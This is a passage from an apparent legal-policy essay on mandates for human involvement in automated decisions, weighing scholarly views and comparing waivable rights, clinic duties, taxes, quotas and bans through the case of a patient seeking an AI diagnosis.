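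Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as favouring better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Europe's version of the right has failed to secure accuracy, dignity or its other aims, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that the general argument that people's flaws justify using machines leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations in judging a person.

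Huq partly agrees with them, since he considers machines unsuitable for ethical decisions. But he based this view on what the predictive software of 2020 could do. Current AI systems can weigh new evidence and give reasons for a moral judgment. Anyone who wants to reserve such decisions for people therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the limits of that earlier software.

His criticism only partly applies to a mandate meant to remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping humans involved. He worries that scattered individuals will be too weak to use a right against powerful institutions, but a mandate applies even when nobody complains. An insurer has no liberty claim against such a mandate, but that does not show that patients benefit from its human reviewers.

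### What each rule would let the patient do

Some of the ways governments can require human involvement restrict the patient's freedom much more than others. The table assumes that her clinic offers both automated and human diagnosis.

| Rule | What she can do tonight | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| A right to a doctor, which she may waive | Waive it and get a diagnosis and prescription | Signing a form |
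| A duty on clinics to have a doctor decide | Ask an AI at home, but not get a prescription | A three-week wait for treatment |
| A $50 tax on automated diagnosis | Pay it and get both | $50 |
| A quota of 40 percent for doctors | Get both if the clinic has automated places left | The risk of a three-week wait |
| A full ban on AI diagnosis | Nothing | A three-week wait without even an AI's opinion |

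The waiver suits her best but gives other patients the least protection. A clinic could press people to sign it, as employers can with the opt-out from Europe's 48-hour working week. The law could forbid discounts for patients who waive the right, but a clinic could still make those who keep it wait longer.

A duty on institutions restricts her more than a tax would here, because she cannot pay to avoid it. If the duty covered only refusals, as Iowa's law on advance approval of treatment does, software could approve her prescription, and a doctor would have to decide only if the clinic was going to turn her down. That would restrict her very little, since few patients want software to be free to refuse them.

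The tax leaves her free only if she can afford it. Mill thought that taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get differed only in degree from banning it, since a higher price bans it for anyone who can't pay. He accepted taxes on alcohol when the state needed the revenue. By his reasoning, a tax that pays for the town's doctors is easier to defend than one meant to discourage her. The town could also exempt poor patients.

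Under the quota, her freedom depends on what other people want. If 80 of every 100 patients prefer software and the clinic may automate only 60 diagnoses, 20 of them must see a doctor anyway. The clinic could pay patients to give up their automated places, so that those who minded least would see the doctor.

A full ban would also need the most intrusive enforcement. An inspector can check how a clinic makes its diagnoses, but officials could stop a patient from showing her rash to an AI at home only by censoring the software on her phone or monitoring what she asked it.
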